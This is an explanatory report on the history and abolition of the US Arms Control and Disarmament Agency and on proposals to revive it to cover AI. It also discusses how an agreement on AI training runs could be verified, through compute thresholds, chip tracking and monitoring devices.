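# Proposals to revive the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for AI

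## What was the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and why was it abolished?

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was a small federal agency that prepared and negotiated arms control agreements from 1961 until 1999, when the State Department absorbed it. Several former officials and scholars have since called for a successor, including Ratz in *Organizing for Arms Control* (2013), Goodby and Koplow in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* (2021), and the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken in *Bring back the Arms Control Agency*, published in The Hill. Goodby, Koplow and Bracken include artificial intelligence among their reasons, along with nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and weapons in space.

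Arms control is cooperation between rivals to reduce the risk, damage or cost of war through limits on weapons or other agreed measures. Disarmament strictly means getting rid of weapons, but the law that created ACDA gave both terms a single broad definition. It covered actions under an international agreement that ranged from identifying and inspecting armed forces and armaments to eliminating them.

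Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement and judging whether that evidence is good enough. Nuclear testing, the first large problem ACDA took on, shows why this is difficult. In 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked out what policing a test ban would require. According to Daalder and Destler (2001), in *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council*, they concluded that 160 monitoring stations could identify explosions in the atmosphere and under water down to one kiloton, but that underground blasts below five kilotons might be mistaken for earthquakes. Telling the two apart could require an on-site inspection, which is a visit by inspectors from another party or an international body to a place covered by an agreement. The two countries then disagreed over how many inspections to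 allow. In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three a year. The United States had recently asked for twenty, and talks in New York the next month failed because of the difference, according to Goodby in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*.

The interagency process is the set of meetings and papers through which US departments settle a common position for the president. How it is organized can decide the result. At a roundtable that Daalder and Destler moderated, Morton Halperin, a Pentagon official in the late 1960s, described two attempts to limit biological weapons. In about 1968 the secretary of state asked the secretary of defense what he thought of a ban. The question was passed down through the joint chiefs of staff and the army to the people who ran the weapons program. They said no, and nobody above them wanted to overrule them. In 1969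 the White House instead asked for a list of options with the arguments for and against each. The chairman of the joint chiefs, who now had to make his case to the president in person, conceded that the military could do without the weapons, and the president gave them up. Halperin thought that presidents get their way on the biggest questions whatever the procedure, and that procedure matters more for the questions just below those.

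### The 1961 statute

President Eisenhower first put disarmament under a White House adviser, Harold Stassen, who clashed with the secretary of state. In 1960 his administration set up a disarmament office that was in effect a bureau of the State Department. Neither arrangement satisfied Congress. Muskie (1961), in *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, told the Senate that American negotiators had often been disorganized and not always well prepared. President Kennedy asked John McCloy, an elder statesman respected in both parties, to study the matter, and McCloy recommended a new agency.

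ACDA was kept out of the State Department because the department exists largely to maintain good relations with other countries, which arms control regularly strains. In *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, Graham (2008) gave the Senate the examples of pressing Pakistan about nuclear proliferation and criticizing Russia for apparent treaty violations. In both cases the State Department bureau that handles the country will tend to object, and Graham, ACDA's general counsel for many years, said that the bureau usually wins within the department. According to Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of ACDA, in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* (1997), Kennedy and his advisers also rejected the Defense Department because it sought security by building arms.

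Secretary of State Dean Rusk backed the bill, even though his department stood to lose responsibility for disarmament. He testified that disarmament raised technical, scientific and military problems that were in many respects outside the department's formal concerns. But former defense secretary Robert Lovett feared the agency would become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks", according to *ACDA*, a short history by Krepon, a former member of the agency's staff.

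Under the U.S. Congress' *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961), which became law on September 26, the director was the chief adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state. He had primary responsibility for the subject within the government, under the secretary's direction. Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, had explained that the director would report directly to the secretary. He could also go straight to the president, but had to tell the secretary when he did so and what he advised. Kennedy intended him to attend every National Security Council meeting that dealt with disarmament. The Act also allowed the president to set up a procedure for hearing the director's side when he and another department could not settle a major dispute. Koplow, in *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, observes that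 the agency's influence rose and fell with the director's closeness to the president and the secretary.

The Act also required the agency to be able to supply the scientific, economic, political, military, psychological and technological information needed for a realistic policy. The director could carry out or commission research on, for example, ways of detecting weapons tests, what can be learned about arms spending from national budgets, and the training of inspectors. For this work, ACDA borrowed officers from the foreign service and the armed forces, and hired chemists, biologists and physicists from universities for renewable two-year terms. In *Public Law 95-108* (1977), the U.S. Congress added a duty to report on whether the United States could adequately verify the agreements it proposed or accepted.

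The Act let ACDA's director plan for the "inspection and control systems" that treaties might create and, where the law authorized it, run the American part of them. That could have meant managing reconnaissance satellites and sending inspectors abroad. The U.S. Government Manual (1998) still listed the function shortly before the agency closed, but Goodby and Koplow write that ACDA never took on those missions, which were large and expensive and would have taken away its single focus. The agency was also too small for them. It generally had about 200 staff, and *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Tierney, 1995) puts its annual budget in the mid-1990s at $61.2 million. ACDA could work out how a treaty should be verified, but the equipment and people needed to do it were in other agencies.

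### Treaties and setbacks

The agency had its best years at the start, under William Foster, who was director from 1961 to 1968. In that time it helped produce the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons.

The test ban is the best documented of these. In the summer of 1962 ACDA staff drafted two treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and included elaborate inspection rules. The other exempted underground tests, so most experts thought sensors alone could detect violations. The Soviet Union rejected both that August. When Khrushchev accepted the idea of a limited ban in July 1963, negotiators in Moscow worked from the shorter draft and finished within eleven days. Goodby, who handled test ban negotiations at ACDA, thinks it likely that without the agency the key decisions would have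 slipped to a second Kennedy term. He has a stake in that judgment, but his account is fair. He says the same of the British prime minister's persistent lobbying, and he notes that historians generally credit the Cuban missile crisis for Khrushchev's change of mind. ACDA contributed a finished draft and steady advocacy while the larger departments had other priorities.

Graham says that ACDA argued for the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost single-handedly inside the government, against State Department officials who wanted a shared NATO nuclear force, and that the treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. Goodby's history complicates this a little, since Rusk was himself pursuing a declaration against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1963, and Goodby traces the treaty back to that interest. The opposition Goodby describes came from particular offices, chiefly the department's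 policy planners and its European bureau, but these were the offices Kennedy had worried about.

Even then, ACDA had little influence over policy on the weapons that mattered most. Halperin recalled that when officials under President Johnson prepared the first proposal for talks on long-range nuclear arms, the agency was "in and out" and had no part in the serious meetings.

Those talks, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), took place under President Nixon, with Foster's successor, Gerard Smith, as lead negotiator. The talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles in 1972. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was conducting his own diplomacy through a private channel. According to Krepon, Kissinger had the government's experts work on tangential analysis while he made the important moves from the White House. The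 secretary of state, William Rogers, knew no more than Smith did, so a cabinet seat would not have helped Smith.

Senator Henry Jackson attacked the SALT I agreements, and in 1973 the White House cut ACDA's budget by 30 percent. Keeny, then its assistant director for science and technology, recalled that Nixon fired all the negotiators and their principal staff. The new director, Fred Iklé, was skeptical of arms control and brought in analysts who shared his views. Krepon traces a lasting split within ACDA to this point, while Graham credits Iklé with restoring the agency. Both may be right, since ACDA could have regained its standing even as its views changed. President Carter's director, Paul Warnke, led the SALT II negotiations but resigned in 1978 to avoid becoming a distraction in the coming fight over ratification.

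Under President Reagan, the agency often worked against the purpose Congress had created it to serve. Early in his presidency, it usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to conclude them. Keeny judged that its leaders in the 1980s were "as often opponents as advocates of arms control". Independence does not guarantee advocacy, because a president who dislikes arms control appoints the director, and a small agency is easy to take over. Under the first President Bush, Secretary of State James Baker and a few senior officials made rapid progress with Moscow by bypassing the bureaucracy, including ACDA.

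The agency's last successes came in the 1990s. It led US preparations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons. In 1995 it helped win the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it led US negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, completed in 1996. It did this while the Clinton administration left senior posts at the agency empty and kept agency officials out of key policy meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* (1999).

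### The case for renewal and the case for abolition

By the end of the Cold War, few people thought ACDA could go on as it was. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, described the agency as much diminished in *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), which Krepon co-wrote. Most arms control ambassadors now worked in the State Department, experienced staff had left, and money for research had dwindled. ACDA still had superior expertise in only a few areas, such as chemical disarmament, nuclear non-proliferation and multilateral diplomacy. The report nonetheless preferred to rebuild the agency to focus on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It argued that other departments had weak records on non-proliferation and on carrying out treaties, and that nothing suggested they would improve once ACDA was gone.

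Tierney, who had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, made the opposite case in February 1995 for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He argued that existing treaties would take decades to implement and that too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate agency. He proposed giving negotiations to the State Department, treaty implementation to Defense, and nuclear testing and related technical questions to Energy. He also thought it wrong in principle to give an agency the job of promoting arms control as the preferred answer to security problems, when it is one of several means.

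The claim about negotiations looks weak in hindsight, because the test ban treaty was finished the next year. The objection of principle is stronger, but it overlooks that presidents never heard only from ACDA, and that the Pentagon had plenty of advocates. Holum, the agency's last director, defended its record in *Looking Back* (2005), writing that "Clashing perspectives make better policy." Tierney himself saw some value in distance from the departments, since he wanted an independent bipartisan commission to judge whether other countries complied with treaties.

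The State Department had wanted to absorb ACDA for years. Baker told Goodby in 1992 that he favored a merger, and both of President Clinton's secretaries of state, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, strongly favored one too. In a 1993 administration review, the Defense Department's civilian leadership and the Energy Department supported an independent ACDA. The White House, the CIA and the joint chiefs' office were benignly neutral, and only the State Department was opposed. Vice President Gore rejected another State Department plan in early 1995.

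### The bargain over the Chemical Weapons Convention

After Republicans won the Senate in the 1994 elections, Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. In March 1995 he proposed folding ACDA and two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department. Congress passed a milder bill that would have required the president to choose one agency to abolish, which most people assumed would be ACDA. Clinton vetoed it in April 1996.

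Helms then gained leverage from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he opposed and had kept in his committee for months. The administration badly wanted the Senate to approve the treaty before it took effect on April 29, 1997, because otherwise the United States could not join as an original party, with the most influence over how inspectors would verify the ban. In December 1996, according to Graham, the White House told Holum that ACDA's "independent box" on the government's organization chart had to disappear. Holum was in a weak position anyway. All four of his assistant directors' posts were soon vacant, and Helms could refuse to act on nominees.

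On April 17 the Senate leadership announced that it would debate the convention the following week. The White House announced the merger the next day. Everyone involved denied a trade. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reorganises Foreign Policy Structure* (1997) quoted Clinton as saying there was "no linkage" and reported that a Gore adviser, Elaine Kamarck, called the timing a coincidence. Clinton's press secretary was less categorical, saying the plan created "a different environment" for the Senate's other business. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* (1998) found no explicit link, but reported that many close observers thought the president had to make concessions on the agencies to get his treaty considered. Graham, Keeny and Krepon all describe a deal. Although they were ACDA veterans with reason to resent the outcome, the December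 message and the dates fit a deal better than a coincidence. The treaty probably determined when the merger happened and who could stop it, but people inside the administration had wanted the merger before then.

Saving money was not a major reason for abolishing the agency. Kamarck warned that the merger would save little money and eliminate few jobs, according to Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997).

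President Clinton announced the merger in April 1997, but he could not complete it without Congress. The House and Senate had largely agreed on the reorganization by that November, but the same bill contained abortion restrictions on family planning aid, and Clinton promised to veto it. Congress later moved the reorganization into a large spending bill, which he signed on October 21, 1998. The law set a deadline of April 1, 1999, and ACDA closed that day.

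The agency's officials had used the two years to bargain. In *Reinventing State, ACDA, USIA and AID* (1997), the White House promised to preserve the agency's "unique advocacy role" within the State Department. A new under secretary would take over the director's work and could write to the president through the secretary of state, who had to forward the memorandum but could attach a comment. Holum, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* (2013), recalls settling this last point with Albright in her car. He made his case on the way to a White House meeting, where they took opposite sides. On the way back she said, "Well, that worked well," and agreed to the plan. A presidential directive of June 1998 added that the under secretary should be invited to every National Security Council meeting on arms control.

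## Who wants the agency back, and what would it do?

The State Department ran the new arrangement for about 20 months, until President Clinton left office. President George W. Bush's appointees saw little value in formal arms control, and in 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice merged the department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into one. By 2008, two of the officials who had negotiated ACDA's move into the department were telling Congress that an independent agency would be better.

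### Proposals from 2008 to 2013

The two were Graham and Norman Wulf, a former ACDA nonproliferation official. Graham asked Congress to re-establish an independent agency by law. If that proved politically impossible, he wanted Congress to enforce the 1998 terms, with separate bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation, a leading role for them in the interagency process, and a seat for the under secretary at the National Security Council. At their hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2009), Wulf presented a report by a volunteer task force whose members could not agree on whether to recommend a separate agency. Andrew Semmel, who had recently left a senior nonproliferation post at the State Department, called himself "somewhat agnostic" and pointed out that this would be the third major reorganization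 in ten years.

That July, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, published a list of options for the next president, *Fact Sheet on Strengthening Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (Reif, 2008). One option was a separate agency, either outside the State Department, as ACDA had been, or inside it with its own budget and staff, like the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-independent part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. Reif expected the legislation for either to take several years, and also listed smaller changes, such as new White House advisers.

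Ratz, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2013, recommended an independent, specialized agency for weapons of mass destruction. He drew on case studies and interviews to argue that the merger had weakened the government's decisions and analysis. Holum agreed with that assessment but doubted that anyone could rebuild ACDA as it was. Its legal office, which had an exhaustive record of past negotiations, was probably gone for good. He preferred a small independent agency that would have protected funding, deal with Congress directly, and borrow administrative support from the State Department or elsewhere.

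### The Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency

These proposals dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Goodby and Koplow added artificial intelligence in an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on January 12, 2021, eight days before President Biden took office. Goodby had taken part in East-West security negotiations since the 1950s. Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, had worked for ACDA's director and as a lawyer in the Defense Department.

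Goodby and Koplow proposed a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency. They wanted a broader name than "arms control and disarmament" because the agency would handle more than treaties that limit weapons. It could also work on transparency measures between armed forces, and on programs like the one that helped former Soviet states destroy nuclear and other weapons after the Cold War. It would gather technical experts to advise on new problems, and would supply analysis and staff for traditional nuclear negotiations, especially on verification. Goodby and Koplow thought future agreements might often be rules of the road, or restraint that each country practices as long as the other does, and that numerical limits might matter less in some fields.

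Their reasons resembled those for the US Space Force, which had recently become a separate military service. A new agency would show that the country took the subject seriously. It would give one senior leader and a staff full-time responsibility, although other departments would keep large roles. It would also offer specialists a career, which the State and Defense Departments struggle to do because they rotate staff through very different jobs.

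Goodby and Koplow mention AI twice in the article. They list "the emergence of artificial intelligence in lethal autonomous weapon systems" among the technologies that governments must confront before it is too late, and they name AI and cyber matters as subjects on which the agency could give policymakers novel advice. They do not say what an agreement on AI would limit or how anyone would check compliance. The danger they name is weapons that can attack without a human decision. They do not discuss limits on training runs, the computations that produce AI models.

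### Bracken's proposal and its cost

The Hill published Bracken's article between April 2021 and June 2022. The article mentions testimony he gave to the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 28, 2021, and a photo caption describes a June 2022 meeting as upcoming.

Bracken wants ACDA itself back, free of control by the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA. His agency would put less emphasis on negotiation than Goodby and Koplow's, and would mainly study where the arms race might lead and lobby inside the government for ways to control it. He mentions AI once, in a list of new technologies that also includes cyberattacks and war in space, and does not say what the agency should do about AI.

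Tierney had objected in 1995 to an official lobby for arms control. Bracken answers that lobbying already runs heavily against arms control. He argues that fights over the military budget drive policy and that arms control has lost support in Congress, the Pentagon and the universities, so that his own students at Yale have not heard of the Cold War debates over new weapons.

Bracken calls the cost trivial. He writes that the United States plans to buy 600 new missiles, and that buying one fewer would pay for the agency. ACDA's mid-1990s budget of $61.2 million is roughly $130 million at today's prices. Bracken gives no price for a missile, but one would have to cost about that much to fund the agency for one year. Because the agency would need funding every year, running it for ten years would cost about $1.3 billion, or ten such missiles.

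His arithmetic is therefore imprecise, though the agency would cost little compared with the weapons. The Congressional Budget Office projects that US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion through 2034, according to a Reuters report listed in the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). An agency of the old size would add about 0.14 percent to that. But the old size may be too small for the new agenda. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reported that ACDA never had more than 250 positions, and an agency that ran inspections or hired AI engineers at competitive salaries would cost much more per year.

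### The reasoning behind the proposals

The case for a successor agency rests on four claims: rivals' weapons programs raise questions that no department is responsible for; large departments neglect those questions; a single-mission agency with its own career track keeps the experts who can answer them; and direct access to the president gets those experts' views heard.

Bracken uses the hotline between Washington and Moscow to illustrate the problem of ownership. He writes that for years the Pentagon sidelined both the hotline and better nuclear command and control to prevent accidental war. He says no one in government today is asking whether deterrence can work among nine nuclear-armed countries. That is surely too strong, since the State Department still has officials whose job is arms control. It is more plausible that no senior leader works on the question full time, which is closer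 to what Goodby and Koplow claim.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI developers, governments and security experts each see only part of the picture, and that the most important capabilities often appear in private laboratories before regulators understand them. This supports the view that nobody in government is responsible for the issue, but it also means that a new government office could not handle it without working closely with the companies.

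The best evidence of neglect by the departments is a story that Graham told the U.S. Senate. For several years up to about 1990, the law required ACDA, the State Department and the Defense Department to advise the president on whether he could certify that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. Without that certification, the United States could not sell Pakistan military equipment such as fighter-bombers. With a war going on in neighboring Afghanistan, both departments recommended certification year after year, but ACDA always recommended against it. According to Graham, Pakistan had at least the parts of a weapon and could assemble them quickly. When the Afghan war ended, the first President Bush took ACDA's advice.

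The two departments' advice suited their other business with Pakistan, so the story is good evidence for the claim about neglect. It is weaker evidence for the claim about influence, because the president had ACDA's option in front of him every year but accepted it only once the war was no longer an obstacle.

Holum also gives an example from after the merger. Between 2005 and 2007 the Bush administration negotiated an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nonproliferation experts in the State Department argued that the deal would undercut the treaty. They lost inside the department, which wanted better relations with India, and had no way to press their case outside it. Holum concedes that the deal would almost certainly have gone through even with an independent agency, but he thinks such an agency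 might have won better terms, such as an Indian commitment to give up nuclear weapons eventually. Nobody can test that modest claim, but it is a realistic picture of what a small agency can do against a policy the president wants.

Most of the evidence on expertise comes from the State Department's loss of specialists. Ratz found that by most accounts the department had struggled to recruit and keep technical experts, and described a "crowding out" of such people. According to Holum, this happened because the number of senior posts shrank and diplomats took a growing share of the rest. Diplomats change jobs about every three years, and those who stay long enough to master arms control often see their careers stall. Semmel testified that the 2005 merger left the combined bureau with about 16 percent fewer permanent staff than its two predecessors had together, and one office lost nearly half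 its people. Wulf contrasted a civil servant who has worked on a subject for 20 years with a diplomat who took it up last year.

Holum blames these losses on John Bolton as well as on the absorption of ACDA. Bolton, Bush's first under secretary for arms control, disdained formal agreements and let the offices responsible for them decline. A hostile director could have done the same to an independent ACDA. A revived agency for AI would also compete for staff mainly with companies. Shaw and colleagues say that few people understand the security consequences of advanced models and that competition for them is great. A secure government career may not be enough to attract them. The renewable two-year terms on which ACDA borrowed university scientists might work better, at least for people willing to return to industry afterwards.

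Graham told the U.S. Senate that he had once looked through White House logs and found that Gerard Smith, ACDA's director from 1969 to 1973, had 46 private meetings with President Nixon. Smith had real access to the president, but Kissinger was negotiating without Smith's knowledge in those same years. Graham's own experience is better evidence because it concerns a decision that went ACDA's way. As acting director in 1993, he twice cast a separate vote at the National Security Council for extending a moratorium on nuclear tests, a position that ACDA had long been alone in advocating. The moratorium continued, but only Graham's account supports the importance of those votes.

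Wulf argued that an agency inside the State Department would not do as well, because the department would settle its differences internally and bring a single position to the interagency meeting. The other departments might never hear the arms control experts' view. An independent agency brings its own position at every stage. The 1998 terms were meant to give the under secretary a similar right, but Graham thought it "defies human nature" to expect someone to vote against his own boss. As far as he knew, no under secretary in the Bush years had used the direct route to the president.

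### A hostile president

None of this helps much if the president dislikes arms control. Independence did not protect ACDA from the 1973 budget cut, or from leaders in the 1980s who often opposed agreements. Semmel told the senators that an agency may take part in policy discussions and still be ignored if senior leaders do not want it to work.

Graham replies that an agency's structure outlasts the president. A neglected agency keeps its legal powers, so a later leader can restore it, as he says Iklé did in the 1970s. A bureau is easier to eliminate than an agency. Rice eliminated the arms control bureau through a merger in 2005, although Graham believed this required new legislation. Abolishing ACDA took an act of Congress, and the agency closed two years after the announcement.

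The reply is sound, but it concerns recovery and offers no protection while the hostile president is in office. A quick recovery may be good enough for nuclear treaties, which take years to negotiate and can last for decades. It is less useful for AI, because the technology would have changed greatly while the agency lay idle for four or eight years, and its staff's knowledge would be out of date.

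### What the design choices would mean for AI

Goodby and Koplow left the agency's exact form open but described three choices its founding law would have to settle. They did not work out the consequences for AI.

A revived agency could cover nuclear weapons alone or all weapons. Nuclear weapons alone would keep it busy. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, for instance, cannot take effect until the United States and several other countries ratify it. Even a purely nuclear agency would have to deal with AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack and help them decide how to respond. Shaw and colleagues worry that AI in those systems could change how governments interpret warnings. Diplomats have made little progress on this, and at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft text. Only a broader mandate would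 cover autonomous weapons and limits on training runs, and Goodby and Koplow hope that ideas from one field would help in others. But a staff of a few hundred might put the urgent nuclear work first and leave AI until later, repeating the neglect that the agency is supposed to fix.

The law would also have to settle the agency's relation to the State Department. Goodby and Koplow think ACDA was usually most effective when it worked closely with the department, whose building it shared. But in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying limits on advanced AI, Daley (2026) expects laboratories, cloud companies, chip makers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies to carry out much of any agreement. An AI negotiator would need cooperation from all these groups, none of which the secretary of state commands. This strengthens the case for a direct line to the president. The original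 argument for keeping the agency out of the State Department is weaker for AI, however, because the main resistance may come from officials who want American companies to stay ahead, many of whom work in other departments.

Finally, the agency could stick to policy and negotiation, or it could also carry out inspections. Goodby and Koplow suggest that it might take over some work from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that managed the visits of American and Russian inspectors to each other's nuclear sites. They also consider adding parts of the National Nuclear Security Administration. Experience running inspections helps in designing the next agreement. But these additions would make the agency larger, and Goodby and Koplow credit much of ACDA's success to its small size.

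A policy-only AI agency could stay small, but it would depend on other bodies and on companies to learn about chips and data centers. An agency with inspection duties would probably have to admit foreign inspectors to American data centers, most of which are privately owned, as well as send Americans abroad, since rivals rarely grant access without getting it in return. Daley notes that monitors checking the size of a training run might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training work itself, and could learn how a laboratory organizes its most valuable process. The agency would have to protect American companies' secrets while looking for cheating by others.

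Combining inspection and negotiation in one organization has another drawback, which Holum saw in the State Department after the merger. Officials who want an agreement have a reason to conclude that they can verify it. ACDA had dealt with this by keeping its verification staff in a separate bureau, and an AI agency that did both jobs would need a similar separation.

### Since 2021

The published case for giving a revived agency a role in AI still amounts to a few sentences. At a George Washington University event in October 2021, former officials debated reinstating ACDA (The GW Hatchet, 2021), but no proposal from 2022 to 2026 appears to link the agency with AI. When the State Department planned another merger of its arms control bureaus in April 2025, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association credited ACDA with the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not ask for its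 return. As the government's own expertise shrank, he wanted new sources of funding to maintain expertise in universities, nonprofit groups and private companies.

Recent writers on AI arms control have proposed other institutions. Shaw, Herzog and Potter work at or with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, which brought together more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies in April 2026. They want a standing forum in which laboratories, governments and weapons experts agree on restraint before dangerous capabilities spread. They think treaties work best when states can define, limit and monitor what is being controlled, and that AI fits this poorly because its main effects may come through the other systems it changes. According to Shaw and colleagues, several states and leading AI companies have endorsed the idea of a forum. It would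 not replace a national agency, because someone would still have to work out the American position and speak for it.

Daley's proposal is closer to traditional arms control. Under the agreement he imagines, the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance, and a jointly run technical body would check the records. He wants government agencies, laboratories and chip makers to begin testing monitoring methods before anyone negotiates. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the test ban treaty's verification system. He adds that the group could rely on existing arms control institutions, and that the work on AI cannot take two decades. He does not say which American office should organize it.

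## What technical work would an agreement on AI require?

Any American office preparing for an agreement like Daley's would have to do a lot of technical work before negotiations began. His case is detailed enough to show what experts at a successor to ACDA would have to know and decide, though he does not propose reviving the agency.

Under Daley's proposed US–China agreement, any training run above a set amount of computation on certain chips would have to be declared, and monitors would follow it. An undeclared run above that amount would be a violation. Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centers to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. The joint technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match.

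The agreement does not limit how powerful a model may be. Daley considers this exchange of warnings a weaker bargain than a cap, and thinks it plausible only while neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. He leaves out other countries for simplicity, although a real agreement would need to include those that host advanced chips and cloud services.

### Choosing what to count

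Governments worry about what a model can do, but outsiders cannot easily see this. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and that a country could update its software as soon as the inspectors left. Chips are easier to monitor because training a leading model occupies thousands of them for weeks. Running the finished model generally takes much less computation, so Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controls on computation work best at the training stage.

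According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, a threshold can refer to the total number of operations or to the number that chips can perform per second. Daley's rule uses the total, which monitors can get only from records of the whole run. But they can estimate a cluster's speed from the number and type of its chips, which would help them judge whether an undeclared site matters. The experts would also have to list the chips that count. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors could also be used to violate an agreement.

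Even the word "operation" needs a definition, because chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov writes that older chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. Negotiators would have to decide how to convert 8-bit operations into 16-bit ones. They would also have to decide whether the total includes the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and whether a company that keeps training the same model for months has done one run or several.

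Governments have got details like these wrong in the past. Before the First World War, they banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the two governments choose 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and assume that it achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice, since chips in a large cluster spend time waiting for data and for one another. The run then needs:

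10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish the run in about 29 days, one of 10,000 in about 290 days, and one of 8,000 in about a year. If American experts thought that China might spend a year on a secret run, they would need a good chance of finding a hidden cluster of 8,000 chips. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more models, but the experts would then have to find a cluster of 800 chips, which would be easier to hide.

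A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would require more declarations over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed that level. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A small staff could study 30 training runs individually, but probably not 200.

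Recent figures from Anthropic show the limits of using training computation as a measure. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An agreement with a 10^26 threshold would have given China no warning of most new models from a leading American company. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that the company now recommends a threshold of 10^25 for domestic regulation and that outsiders had generally overestimated its computation. Projections like Epoch AI's are therefore a rough guide at best, and negotiators would need the companies' own numbers.

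backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Nesov's answer was that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require, and that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. That seems right, but it means that somebody has to find out where the dangerous abilities begin, and keep finding out.

### What each side would show the other

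Monitors of an AI agreement would have to track the computation itself. Guarding the gates of a data center would not help, because a model can leave over a cable. Arms inspectors could rely on watching the gates when they were monitoring missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

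*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that both sides would examine and approve before installation. Some would tap the network inside a data center and log a random sample of the traffic between servers or chips. Others would measure how much power the chips draw. A cheater would have to fool both kinds of device. Monitors could also repeat part of the declared work and check whether the results match, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls partial re-running.

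These methods work only at sites the monitors know about. To make secret sites harder to build, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at intervals between manufacture and destruction. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, to an undeclared site. If inspectors ask to see 300 registered chips at random, the chance that they pick none of the missing ones is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so a few hundred checks would probably reveal a diversion this large. Random checks cannot detect chips that were never registered, such as smuggled chips or those from a secret production line.

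Monitors would want to exempt small data centers to save work. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training may let someone combine many small clusters, each of which looks harmless alone, into one large training run. The exemption would need a size limit, and experts would have to lower it as distributed training improved.

The joint technical body would be unusual. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that two-country treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. However, inspectors from permanent institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. An AI agreement would need continuous remote monitoring, with visits as a backup, so Daley has good reason to propose a joint body. American lawyers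 would still want a promise, common in Soviet-American treaties, that neither side would interfere with the other's satellites and other means of surveillance.

### Protecting secrets

All this evidence would also give a rival information it wants. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security.

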